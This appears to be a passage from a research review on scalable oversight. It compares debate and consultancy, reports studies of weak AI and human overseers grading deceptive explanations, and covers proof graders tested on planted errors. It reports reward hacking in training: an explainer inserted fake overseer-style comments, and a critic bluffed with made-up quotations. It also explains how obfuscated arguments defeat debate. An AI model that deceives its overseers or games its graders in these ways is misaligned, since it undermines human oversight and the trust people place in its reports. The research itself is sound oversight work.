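Only wrong answers count toward n, so if half of the 300 puzzles came with right answers, the bound would be 2%. An experimenter who wants a 1% bound at each of five levels of effort needed to refute an answer needs 300 wrong answers per level, or 1,500 in total. One false acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for 300 trials.

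The bound applies only to the explainer and the kind of puzzle in the test. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an observed rate, such as the 12 wrong answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted out of 198, from a guarantee that holds whatever the explainer does. Such a guarantee requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. With more training, an explainer that failed 300 times could start to succeed often, as happened against some of the overseers that Kirchner and colleagues attacked.

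Puzzles from the same template also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If a program draws 3,000 puzzles at random from one template, the 0.1% bound applies only to that template. The puzzles share a structure and wording, so an overseer that handles one well will probably handle the others well too, but it might still fail on a different template.

Suppose instead that the 3,000 puzzles come from 30 templates, with 100 from each. If the overseer's success depends entirely on the template, the experiment amounts to 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. For cases in between, statisticians use an approximate formula:

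effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here m is the number of puzzles per template, and r is the correlation between the overseer's results on two puzzles from the same template. Even if r is only 0.05, the 3,000 puzzles provide about as much information as 500 independent ones, which gives a bound of 0.6%. The experimenter can't estimate r from a run with no false acceptances, because all the results are the same. A weaker overseer that makes some errors could be used to estimate it, though the correlation may differ between overseers. Adding templates is safer than adding puzzles to existing templates.

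## Grading when explainers disagree, and when the overseer is human

An overseer who reads a single explanation, which may be wrong, has to find its flaws alone. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. They have also tried debate, which adds a second explainer with a reason to look for flaws. Either the two explainers argue for opposite answers, or one argues for an answer and the other criticizes it.

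Consultancy has two forms. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks the answer and usually makes it wrong half the time, so the explainer may have to defend something it knows is false. In open consultancy, the explainer argues for whatever answer it prefers, so its wrong answers are mostly honest mistakes. Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat, because an overseer who agrees with a capable explainer will usually be right.

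### What an opponent adds

The misleading argument that A is a knight includes no check of C's statement. If A were a knight, a knave could not have made that statement. An opponent only has to point this out, and the overseer can then check one statement instead of combining three.

If the explainer avoids mentioning C, the opponent can ask what type C is. If the answer is "a knave", the same objection applies. If it is "a knight", then A and C are the same type, which makes B's statement true, but the argument needs B to be a knave.

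A deceptive opponent can object too. If the first explainer correctly argues that A is a knave, the opponent can answer with the misleading argument and insist that everything fits. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, expected honest explainers to have the advantage because refuting a lie should be easier than lying convincingly. Four studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about whether this holds when the overseer is weak.

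### When a critic helps an AI overseer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right.

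The last column below shows the critic's effect in points of macro-F1. This score weights the overseer's performance on right and wrong answers equally, so an overseer can't score well by accepting everything.

| Explainer and critic | Overseer | Task | Solved alone (explainer, overseer) | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
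| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two effects could be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and that figure is probably the safer estimate. In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced the false-acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the overseer rejected right answers.

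The successful pairs differed from the other two in two ways. Their critics were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than their overseers were when shown only the answer, while in the other pairs the critic and overseer were about equally good. The successful overseers also kept checking the answer themselves. Adding a critic made gpt-oss-20B check less. Among its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, tending instead to summarize the critic's opinion.

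Elasky and colleagues drew this rule from the same five pairs it explains, and they present it as a hypothesis. It is easy to test on generated puzzles, because the experimenter can measure beforehand how well the critic and the overseer each classify the same answers, then check whether the gap between them predicts the benefit.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Overseers gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second independent explainer did not close the gap.

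#### Explainers that must disagree

The critic in that study could agree with a right answer, so the overseer learned something from its verdict alone. Debate did much worse when both sides had to keep disagreeing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level exam questions on which one of two strong models was right and the other wrong. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The overseers, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, averaged these results:

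| What the overseer saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate in which each side kept its first answer | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which either side could change its mind | 62.1% |

After a debate, the overseers did no better than picking one of the two proposed answers at random. In the collaborative version, each explainer looked for the crux, the specific point where the two arguments diverged, and then kept its answer or adopted the other one. The collaborative version beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

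The overseer contributed almost nothing to that success. The explainers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the overseer, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Always accepting the stronger explainer's first answer would have scored 64.6%, but the overseer would have needed to know which explainer was stronger.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the explainers are generally honest, and say that a dishonest one would threaten both methods equally. But the collaborative method seems more vulnerable. Its overseer accepts nearly everything the two explainers agree on, so a deceptive explainer that talks its partner into a wrong answer will nearly always convince the overseer too. In a debate, the honest side at least keeps objecting. Even honest explainers sometimes talked each other into the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap.

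### Training an explainer against a critic

None of these models had been trained for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both explainer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts supply the reward. Here they came from a weaker overseer, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train.

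The overseer voted eight times on each answer. If six votes favored the explainer, the explainer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Unlike in the prover-verifier games, the answer key did not affect the reward. The researchers used it only to evaluate the effects of training.

Without a critic, the explainer learned to exploit the overseer by inserting comments made to look like the overseer's own. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The gain in peak accuracy is only about two percentage points, but preventing the later decline matters more,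 because without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the overseer. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. It still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and it rarely conceded even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, so an objection from such a critic is poor evidence that anything is wrong.

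The explainer's rebuttal helped only when the researchers weakened the overseer by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic bluffed and made up quotations against that overseer, which may be why a rebuttal was useful. Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics mostly erred by accepting wrong answers rather than inventing faults, so their explainers had less to rebut.

In another experiment, the researchers told the explainer to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, apparently because right answers were easier to defend. An experimenter who wants a trained explainer to stay deceptive therefore has to reward wrong answers explicitly, as Kirchner and colleagues did. The researchers also used the answer key to train a critic to convince the overseer of the truth. This critic learned slowly, although one trained only to classify the answers did well.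 An honest explainer may know what is wrong with an argument and still fail to persuade a weak overseer.

### People as overseers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known science and technology. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had constrained an existing market or only supported exploratory research. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The experimenters assigned the sides, so one copy was probably arguing for something it took to be false, though they didn't check what either copy believed.

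Participants chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant rise. Those who questioned a single explainer went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This comparison is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the debate group started ten points lower. If its members had ignored the debate and guessed again, they would still have risen to about 50%. The final percentages correspond to 53 right answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, and chance could easily produce a gap that size.

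More confident people were more often right. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of judgments were right after the debate, compared with 75.0% among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. When group votes were weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

The AI overseers had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could mislead them on more questions than it could help them with. Freshly generated puzzles would avoid this problem.

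#### Overseers who trust the model

People who oversee an AI model often know which answer it favors and that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how this knowledge affects them. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a 2023 OpenAI model, which they knew was usually right. Its own answers were right on three of the four questions.

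After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read arguments for both options. Reading these did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but this group did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so the result needs replicating.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw a model's answers to 48 similar questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The model was again right 75% of the time, and the participants were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether the model gave them research suggestions. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. This happened even in a group offered a $15 bonus for each right answer. Ten people who never saw the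 model's answers also scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who did.

The researchers also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiments, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, participants did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. They may have succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that would stop working once the model knew everything they did.

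Puzzle experiments can easily miss this bias, because if half the explanations are deceptive, overseers soon learn to distrust all of them. A more realistic test would let the explainer be right for a long stretch, then have it argue for a false answer that takes many clues to refute. Comparing these overseers with others who don't know which answer the explainer prefers would show how much the explainer's reputation affects their judgments.

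### Why the debate studies disagree

| Study | Sides | Overseer | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Critic could agree | Weaker AI models | Better than consultancy in three of five pairs |
| Jiang and colleagues | Each explainer kept its own first answer | Much weaker AI models | Worse than two independent explanations |
| Carro and colleagues | Experimenters assigned both sides | People and AI models | People improved, while AI results varied |
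| Kenton and colleagues | Critic earned reward for winning votes against the answer | Weaker AI model | Explainer more accurate, and for longer |

Whether the critic was free to agree probably explains part of the difference between the first two studies. If a good critic disagrees only with answers it thinks are wrong, an overseer can do well by following its verdict. If the critic must always disagree, its disagreement carries no information and the overseer has to judge the arguments.

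The tasks also differ in how easily an overseer can check an objection. The overseer can run through a program by hand on the input where the critic says it fails, or compare a proposed rule with the example grids, but checking an objection about graduate-level chemistry often requires knowledge the overseer lacks. The overseer's ability matters too. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger overseers, debate did about three points better than collaboration.

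No single study varies all these factors, but an experimenter with generated puzzles could change one at a time. For example, the same explainers could argue about the same zebra puzzles, with a critic that is free to agree in one condition and must object in another. Repeating the comparison with explanations that are easier or harder to refute would show whether a critic helps more as the contradiction gets harder to find.

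### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these forms of debate assume that the honest side can point to the flaw. A dishonest explainer can try to prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which is long and contains a false step that neither side can locate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a number that is the product of two very large secret primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest explainer claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and states for each range that it contains no factor. Both sides know that at least one of these statements is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a factor, and no published method can do that fast enough for very large numbers. If the rules require the opponent to pick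 out a false statement, the dishonest explainer usually wins.

#### Estimating instead of locating

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The explainer, called the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose an estimate to challenge and say whether it is too low or too high. In the last round, where a human judges the subclaim directly, the prover's reward is:

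reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

The direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but still rejects the overall conclusion because one of them must be false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 90% of the time and loses 0.9 10% of the time. Its average gain is zero, so it can't profit from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

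A full debate repeats this over several levels, dividing the chosen subclaim into smaller ones each time. In every round before the last, the reward depends on whether the estimator's new estimates are consistent with its previous ones. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on how much more it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step must have only a few.

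#### The assumption about stability

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ should be small. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

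A conclusion based on many studies can be stable. If two thirds of the studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most do. A proof that needs all ten of its steps is much less stable. Misjudging one randomly chosen step gives each step a 10% chance of error but always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the claim about the drug and 1/10,000 for the proof.

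Without stability, the method may reject a sound argument, but on average it still won't reward a false one, which is the safer way to fail. The method is therefore a poor fit for logic puzzles, where a refutation that needs 16 clues fails if any one of them is missing. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs instead.

#### Can generated puzzles reproduce the problem?

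Most puzzles can't be used to test obfuscation, where neither explainer can locate the false step in an argument. If a puzzle has one solution, an opponent that has solved it can show the overseer the complete solution, and nobody needs to find the error in the flawed argument. The answer key doesn't prevent such a test, because the experimenter can use it to locate the false step even when the explainers can't.

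The factoring example reproduces the problem. A program can choose two large primes, multiply them and give the explainers only the product. Because it has the factors, it can identify which of the dishonest explainer's ranges contain one. The opponent can tell that the number isn't prime but can't find the false range. The experimenter can measure how often the overseer accepts the claim, and how this changes when the numbers are small enough for the opponent to factor.

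The overseer must not be able to run a primality test, which would settle the question immediately. Factoring is also an unusually clear-cut case, because a theorem guarantees that a flaw exists. In earlier debate experiments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, obfuscated arguments arose without anyone designing them, and the honest side may have only suspected that something was wrong.

### Chess advisers who may be lying

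Chess lets people get advice from systems that play far better than they do, and a chess engine can grade the advice afterwards. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two kinds of oracle, AI systems that can only give advice. Friendly oracles would be trained to help the player win, and hostile ones to make the player lose. The player gets one at random and knows only the odds of getting each kind, which are bad enough that always ignoring the advice beats always following it.

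A hostile oracle has to find moves that look good but fail later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended terrible ones. The friendly oracle has a related problem, since the best move may look strange to a weaker player. The researchers suggest making the player choose a move before hearing the advice, to detect whether the player uses it. They would then look for the share of friendly oracles below which the player ignores all advice. They also suggest letting the two oracles debate in front of the player.

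*Deception Chess* tried a version of this with people. In the first game, a player called Alex played against a chess program. He had three human advisers, one honest and two trying to make him lose. All four discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but at the end he gave one of the deceivers a 70% chance of being the honest adviser.

That deceiver had given mostly good advice to earn trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before he could. At move 21, he invented a danger to the queen to talk Alex out of the move that he, the deceiver, thought was best. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real and that he had saved Alex from a serious mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. Later in the game, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but everyone found the suggestion too suspicious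 to follow.

The win is very little evidence, though the organizer, Zane, took it as mildly hopeful. The program was weak and Alex never played it without advisers, so he might have won without their help. The advisers weren't much stronger than he was, and their mistakes made honest and deceptive advice harder to tell apart. Zane later wrote that he had organized only two games. A commenter suggested replacing all the participants with language models that can consult chess programs, which would make thousands of games possible.

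Alex's game also shows that a person can make good decisions without knowing whom to trust. He judged the moves rather than the advisers, and found it easier to evaluate a suggested move than to think of one. Identifying the deceiver is a separate skill, which the game RogueAI tests. In a pilot, players detected the deceiver 56.6% of the time. If they were choosing between two suspects, guessing would have scored 50%.

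## Grading generated proofs that contain planted errors

Alex, the chess player, judged moves better than he judged his advisers. An overseer can likewise check the steps of a proof instead of judging whoever wrote it, because each step either follows from earlier lines or doesn't. Researchers usually call an overseer that marks proofs a grader, and they can score it on whether it rejects the proof and whether it finds the first false step.

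### A proof with one invalid step

Natural deduction is a style of formal proof in which the writer may make temporary assumptions and must derive everything else by fixed rules. Here is the misleading argument that A is a knight, written in that style. The letter A stands for "A is a knight", and ¬ means "not".

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ⇔ ¬B | A's statement |
| 2 | B ⇔ (A ⇔ C) | B's statement |
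| 3 | C ⇔ A | C's statement |
| 4 | A | Assumption |
| 5 | ¬B | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | ¬(A ⇔ C) | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬C | Lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | A | Lines 4 to 7 contain no contradiction |

Line 8 is invalid. Lines 4 to 7 establish only that if A is a knight, C is a knave, and no rule lets a writer keep an assumption just because it hasn't yet led to a contradiction. An honest writer would go on to derive C from lines 3 and 4, which contradicts line 7, and conclude ¬A. The words "everything fits" hid this gap in the English version, but in a formal proof the writer has to put a specific claim on line 8, which a program can check.

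A grader might reach the right verdict on this proof by accident, rejecting it after mistakenly flagging line 6. Asking for the first error reveals such accidents, because a grader that guesses gets half the verdicts right but has only about a one in 30 chance of locating the first error in a 30-line proof.

### ProofGrid

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks about writing, checking and repairing formal proofs. One task has 300 proofs in propositional logic. Their median length is 29 lines, and half of the proofs are wrong. The model must say whether each proof is correct and, if not, name the first error.

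A theorem-proving program wrote 38 of the proofs. These were correct by construction, so the researchers planted random errors in some of them. Four language models wrote the other 262, and the researchers left those unchanged because they already contained errors.

The labels came from Athena, an existing proof system, and got extra scrutiny because the proofs use a simpler language. For a separate task, in which models write proofs themselves, the researchers built a checker that overlooks slips in notation and reports the first real failure in the argument. Models often get the logic right but mix up, for example, the rules for taking the left and right halves of "A and B". Compared with a strict checker, the lenient checker raised the average model's proof-writing score by 19 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60% to 94%. In a deception experiment, a strict checker would label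 many sound arguments as false, and a grader that accepted them would wrongly appear to have been fooled.

The proof-checking results also help show whether models are lenient toward their own false proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% on proofs it had written and 89% on proofs by OpenAI's o3, while o3 scored 81% on its own and 92% on Gemini's. o3 accepted its own false proofs 33 percentage points more often than Gemini's, and Gemini accepted its own 10 points less often than o3's. The sample behind o3's difference was small, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou don't treat it as evidence of a bias.

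Models also leave gaps like the one on line 8 when nobody has asked them to mislead. In one problem, GPT-5 had to derive "A and C" from four premises, and the hard part was proving A. It wrote that it would get A from the premise "not C, or A" by considering both cases. The case where A is true is trivial, but in the case where C is false, its formal proof simply asserted A, and the checker stopped there. A reader of the English plan could easily have missed the gap.

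### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Models often write an invalid inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when shown it alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability. Their Epistemic Stability Index measures how consistent a model's answers are across related tasks, such as writing a proof and separately judging whether its steps follow. They found a lot of instability even in the best models they tested, including on tasks where those models scored well.

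Sometimes the disagreement appears within a single proof. The model Magistral derived a contradiction from C and ¬C, commented on the same line that C was "not directly available here", and then continued the proof.

This looks like rationalization. A model writing a proof has a set conclusion to reach, and may write a step because it leads there. When the same step appears alone, the model has no conclusion to reach and less reason to accept the step.

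But a model may reject inferences it wrote itself for reasons other than deception. Judging one inference is easier than writing 30 in a row, and being asked "does this follow?" encourages doubt. A model that rejected nearly every inference would also reject its own bad ones, so the comparison needs valid inferences as a control. The conclusions in these proof-writing tasks also follow from the premises, so the models had no false conclusion to defend.

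An experimenter could still use the comparison to check whether the explainer believes a single step. A proof of a false answer must contain a faulty step, which a solver can find. The experimenter then shows the explainer that step alone, in a new conversation. If the explainer accepts the step, the error was probably an honest mistake. If the explainer rejects it, the explainer was able to recognize the error, which is consistent with either carelessness or deception. Varying what the explainer could gain by misleading the reader would help to distinguish the two.

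### Planted errors in olympiad proofs

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, where no program can check each step. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where each solution is marked from 0 to 7. For each new proof, they chose a target mark at random and damaged enough of the parts that earn points under the marking scheme to lower the proof to that mark. This produced 48 proofs with 71 planted errors in total, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 8 calculation mistakes.

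The two experts who marked these proofs gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. The researchers also measured agreement with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and that penalizes large differences more heavily. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model's agreement with the experts reached 0.70, even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without that material, the best score was 0.53.

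With these materials, most models scored proofs too high. GPT-4o's scores were about 3.1 points too high on average, Gemini 3 Pro's 1.4 and GPT-5's about 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were 1.2 to 1.3 points too high with the materials and 0.4 to 0.6 points too low without them.

The researchers reduced this generosity by having a model write a defense of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then rate how fair the defenses were, returning more often to the promising ones. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts rose from 0.46 with the best voting method to 0.63, and the excess in its marks fell from 1.3 points to 0.3. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was slightly too harsh to begin with, didn't improve. The result fits Palod and colleagues' finding that people benefit from arguments on both sides, but the method needs a reference solution, which an overseer of new work wouldn't have.

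#### Having a model plant the errors

Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also built a pipeline called TROJAN. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a problem, its solution, the marking scheme and the number of points the proof should lose under each heading. It writes a flawed proof, then criticizes it under a different prompt, identifying the errors and judging whether they would lead to the intended deductions. It revises the proof until it has approved it twice in a row, for at most five rounds. The pipeline produced 200 proofs for problems from four competitions.

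The model's own approval is a weak check, so two experts audited 50 of the proofs. Their marks matched the intended ones exactly 67% of the time, came within a point 83% of the time, and differed by more than two points about 10% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about as closely on the 48 handmade proofs, but an experimenter who assumed the model's labels were right would still count some correct grades as errors. The researchers excluded Claude Opus 4.6 from the graders they tested because a model may favor its own work.

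Proofs in which people planted the errors were a little harder to grade. On average, models' agreement with the intended marks was 0.07 lower on these handmade proofs than on a matching set from the pipeline.

### Checking each step or the whole proof

A grader can judge a proof as a whole or check it one step at a time. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, compared the two. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change of state needs a reason, which may be a known result, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Language models then check whether each reason accounts for the whole change.

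The format is meant to expose hidden premises. If an argument relies on an unstated assumption, the writer has to add it to the list at some point, and a judge can then see that nothing supports it. To put the argument that A is a knight into this format, the writer would have to add the claim that C's statement fits, and a judge who tested that claim would find it false.

The test used 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 with web search was the judge in both conditions.

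| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by whole-proof grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

Hidden premises account for nine of the 11 extra errors caught. This supports Saldivar and Slivinski's explanation, which predicted an advantage for hidden premises and fabricated citations but none for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. The result is also encouraging for deception experiments, because leaving something out is the natural way to mislead a reader who checks individual steps.

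The paper reports on false rejections only for a smaller handmade set, where neither method rejected any of six correct proofs. Six proofs are too few to rule out a false-rejection rate as high as 39%.

In ordinary use, the system declined to certify many right answers. On 185 difficult exam questions, it left 80 answers uncertified, and 58 of those were right, which is 37% of all the right answers the solver gave. For some of the 58, the system couldn't rewrite the reasoning in its format, so the method can fail to certify right answers even when no judge makes a mistake.

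### Wrong proofs dressed up to look right

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of proofs, each with a right and a wrong proof of the same theorem, written in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the wrong versions in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. It changed one small detail, made typical model mistakes, wrote a long and sophisticated proof that fails, replaced the proof with Python code, or added explanatory comments to a proof that was already wrong. It wrote these comments as rationalizations, under instructions to ignore correctness and only justify the proof.

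The graders saw each pair of proofs twice, with the order swapped the second time, and got credit only if they picked the right proof both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| Wrong proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | CompassJudger-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 40% | 34% |
| Python instead of Lean | 72% | 38% | 100% |
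| Typical model mistakes | 50% | 46% | 12% |
| Long, sophisticated proof | 60% | 36% | 2% |

CompassJudger, a model trained to compare answers, always caught answers written in Python instead of Lean but almost never rejected the long wrong proofs. A grader can score low by preferring wrong proofs or by giving a different verdict when the two answers swap places. Across all 250 pairs, CompassJudger gave the same verdict in both orders 76% of the time and the right verdict in both orders 35% of the time, so it preferred the wrong proof in both orders about 41% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the wrong proof in both orders only about 5% of the time. Most of its failures were inconsistent verdicts, which repeated grading could reveal.

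The scores don't establish whether the comments and the length misled the graders. Ulusan and colleagues didn't grade the same wrong proofs without their comments, and the long proofs differ from the short ones in more than length. An experimenter with a proof generator could test the effect of the comments by showing graders each wrong proof with and without them.

Models that specialize in writing Lean proofs were mostly worse graders than general ones. The best specialized model scored 24.4% overall, against 59.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the right proof 95% of the time when it came first and 10% when it came second, so it was mostly choosing the first proof. An overseer's ability to solve a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of how well it will judge someone else's solution.

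### Errors that models make unaided

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. The errors were the models' own rather than planted. Experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, and the researchers then searched for the best way to have a model do the marking. They chose ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median mark. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points.

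Researchers examined 50 proofs where ProofGrader's marks were unstable or far off. When it was too generous, it often gave credit to proofs whose central claims were false but which followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods, such as a custom transformation. It also treated fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. It was too harsh about as often as it was too generous, for instance when it penalized one flaw twice.

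The reference materials especially helped o3 grade weak proofs. Without them, it overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. A grader without such materials can't tell how far a proof has got, so it has to go by how much progress the proof seems to make.

Some graders favored their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many but graded o3's close to the experts' scores. Part of the excess arose because Gemini's proofs were convincing in general, since DeepSeek R1 also gave them about a point too many. o3 graded its own proofs slightly too low, so the leniency hinted at in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results didn't recur. An experimenter who uses related models as explainer and overseer should still check for such leniency.

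Ma and colleagues also used ProofGrader to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. This puts mild pressure on the grader, because the winning proof may be the one that best exploits its weaknesses. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 when experts chose and 2.48 when a model only labeled proofs correct or incorrect. ProofGrader's choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, so 16 attempts weren't enough to exploit it, but an explainer in training makes thousands of attempts.

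### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A comparison by Saldivar and Slivinski suggests that results on planted errors may not carry over to errors that solvers make themselves. Checking each step was clearly better than grading the whole proof on the 95 planted errors, but not on the 185 exam questions, where the errors were the solver's own. Of the 105 exam answers that their system certified, 96 were right, compared with 97 and 98 of the 105 answers in which two whole-answer graders were most confident. The tasks also differ in that the exam key covers only final answers.

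In the other comparison, reference solutions made o3 grade the proofs collected by Ma and colleagues less generously, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more generous toward the proofs damaged by Ospanov and colleagues when it had a reference solution. One likely reason is that a damaged proof is mostly a copy of the reference, so a grader that compares the two will find that nearly everything matches and may give credit for the resemblance. This is only a guess, because the models and instructions also differed, but an experimenter could test it by planting errors in a correct proof that takes a different route from the reference.

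Planted errors can also be too easy to find. If someone changes 5 × 9 = 45 to 5 × 9 = 36 and leaves the rest of the solution alone, the next line will still use 45. A grader can spot the mismatch without checking the multiplication. When a model makes the mistake itself, it uses 36 in the rest of the solution.

A deceptive explanation differs from both because its writer chooses where to put the error and shapes the rest of the proof to hide it. TROJAN comes close, since Claude Opus 4.6 identified its own errors and so evidently knew the proof was wrong, but it was told to lose a set number of points, not to get past a grader. Saldivar and Slivinski say they haven't tested their system against an explainer trained to fool it. In all of these studies somebody can locate the error, whereas in an obfuscated argument neither side can.

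#### Who checks that the error is an error

| Proofs | Source of the errors | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | Random edits by a program, and models' own errors | Proof-checking program |
| Ulusan and colleagues | Mostly written by another model | Lean, except for the Python versions |
| Ospanov and colleagues, handmade | The researchers | Two experts |
| Ospanov and colleagues, TROJAN | Another model | The same model, with experts auditing a quarter |
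| Saldivar and Slivinski | Machine-generated | No separate check described |
| Ma and colleagues | Models' own errors | Experts |

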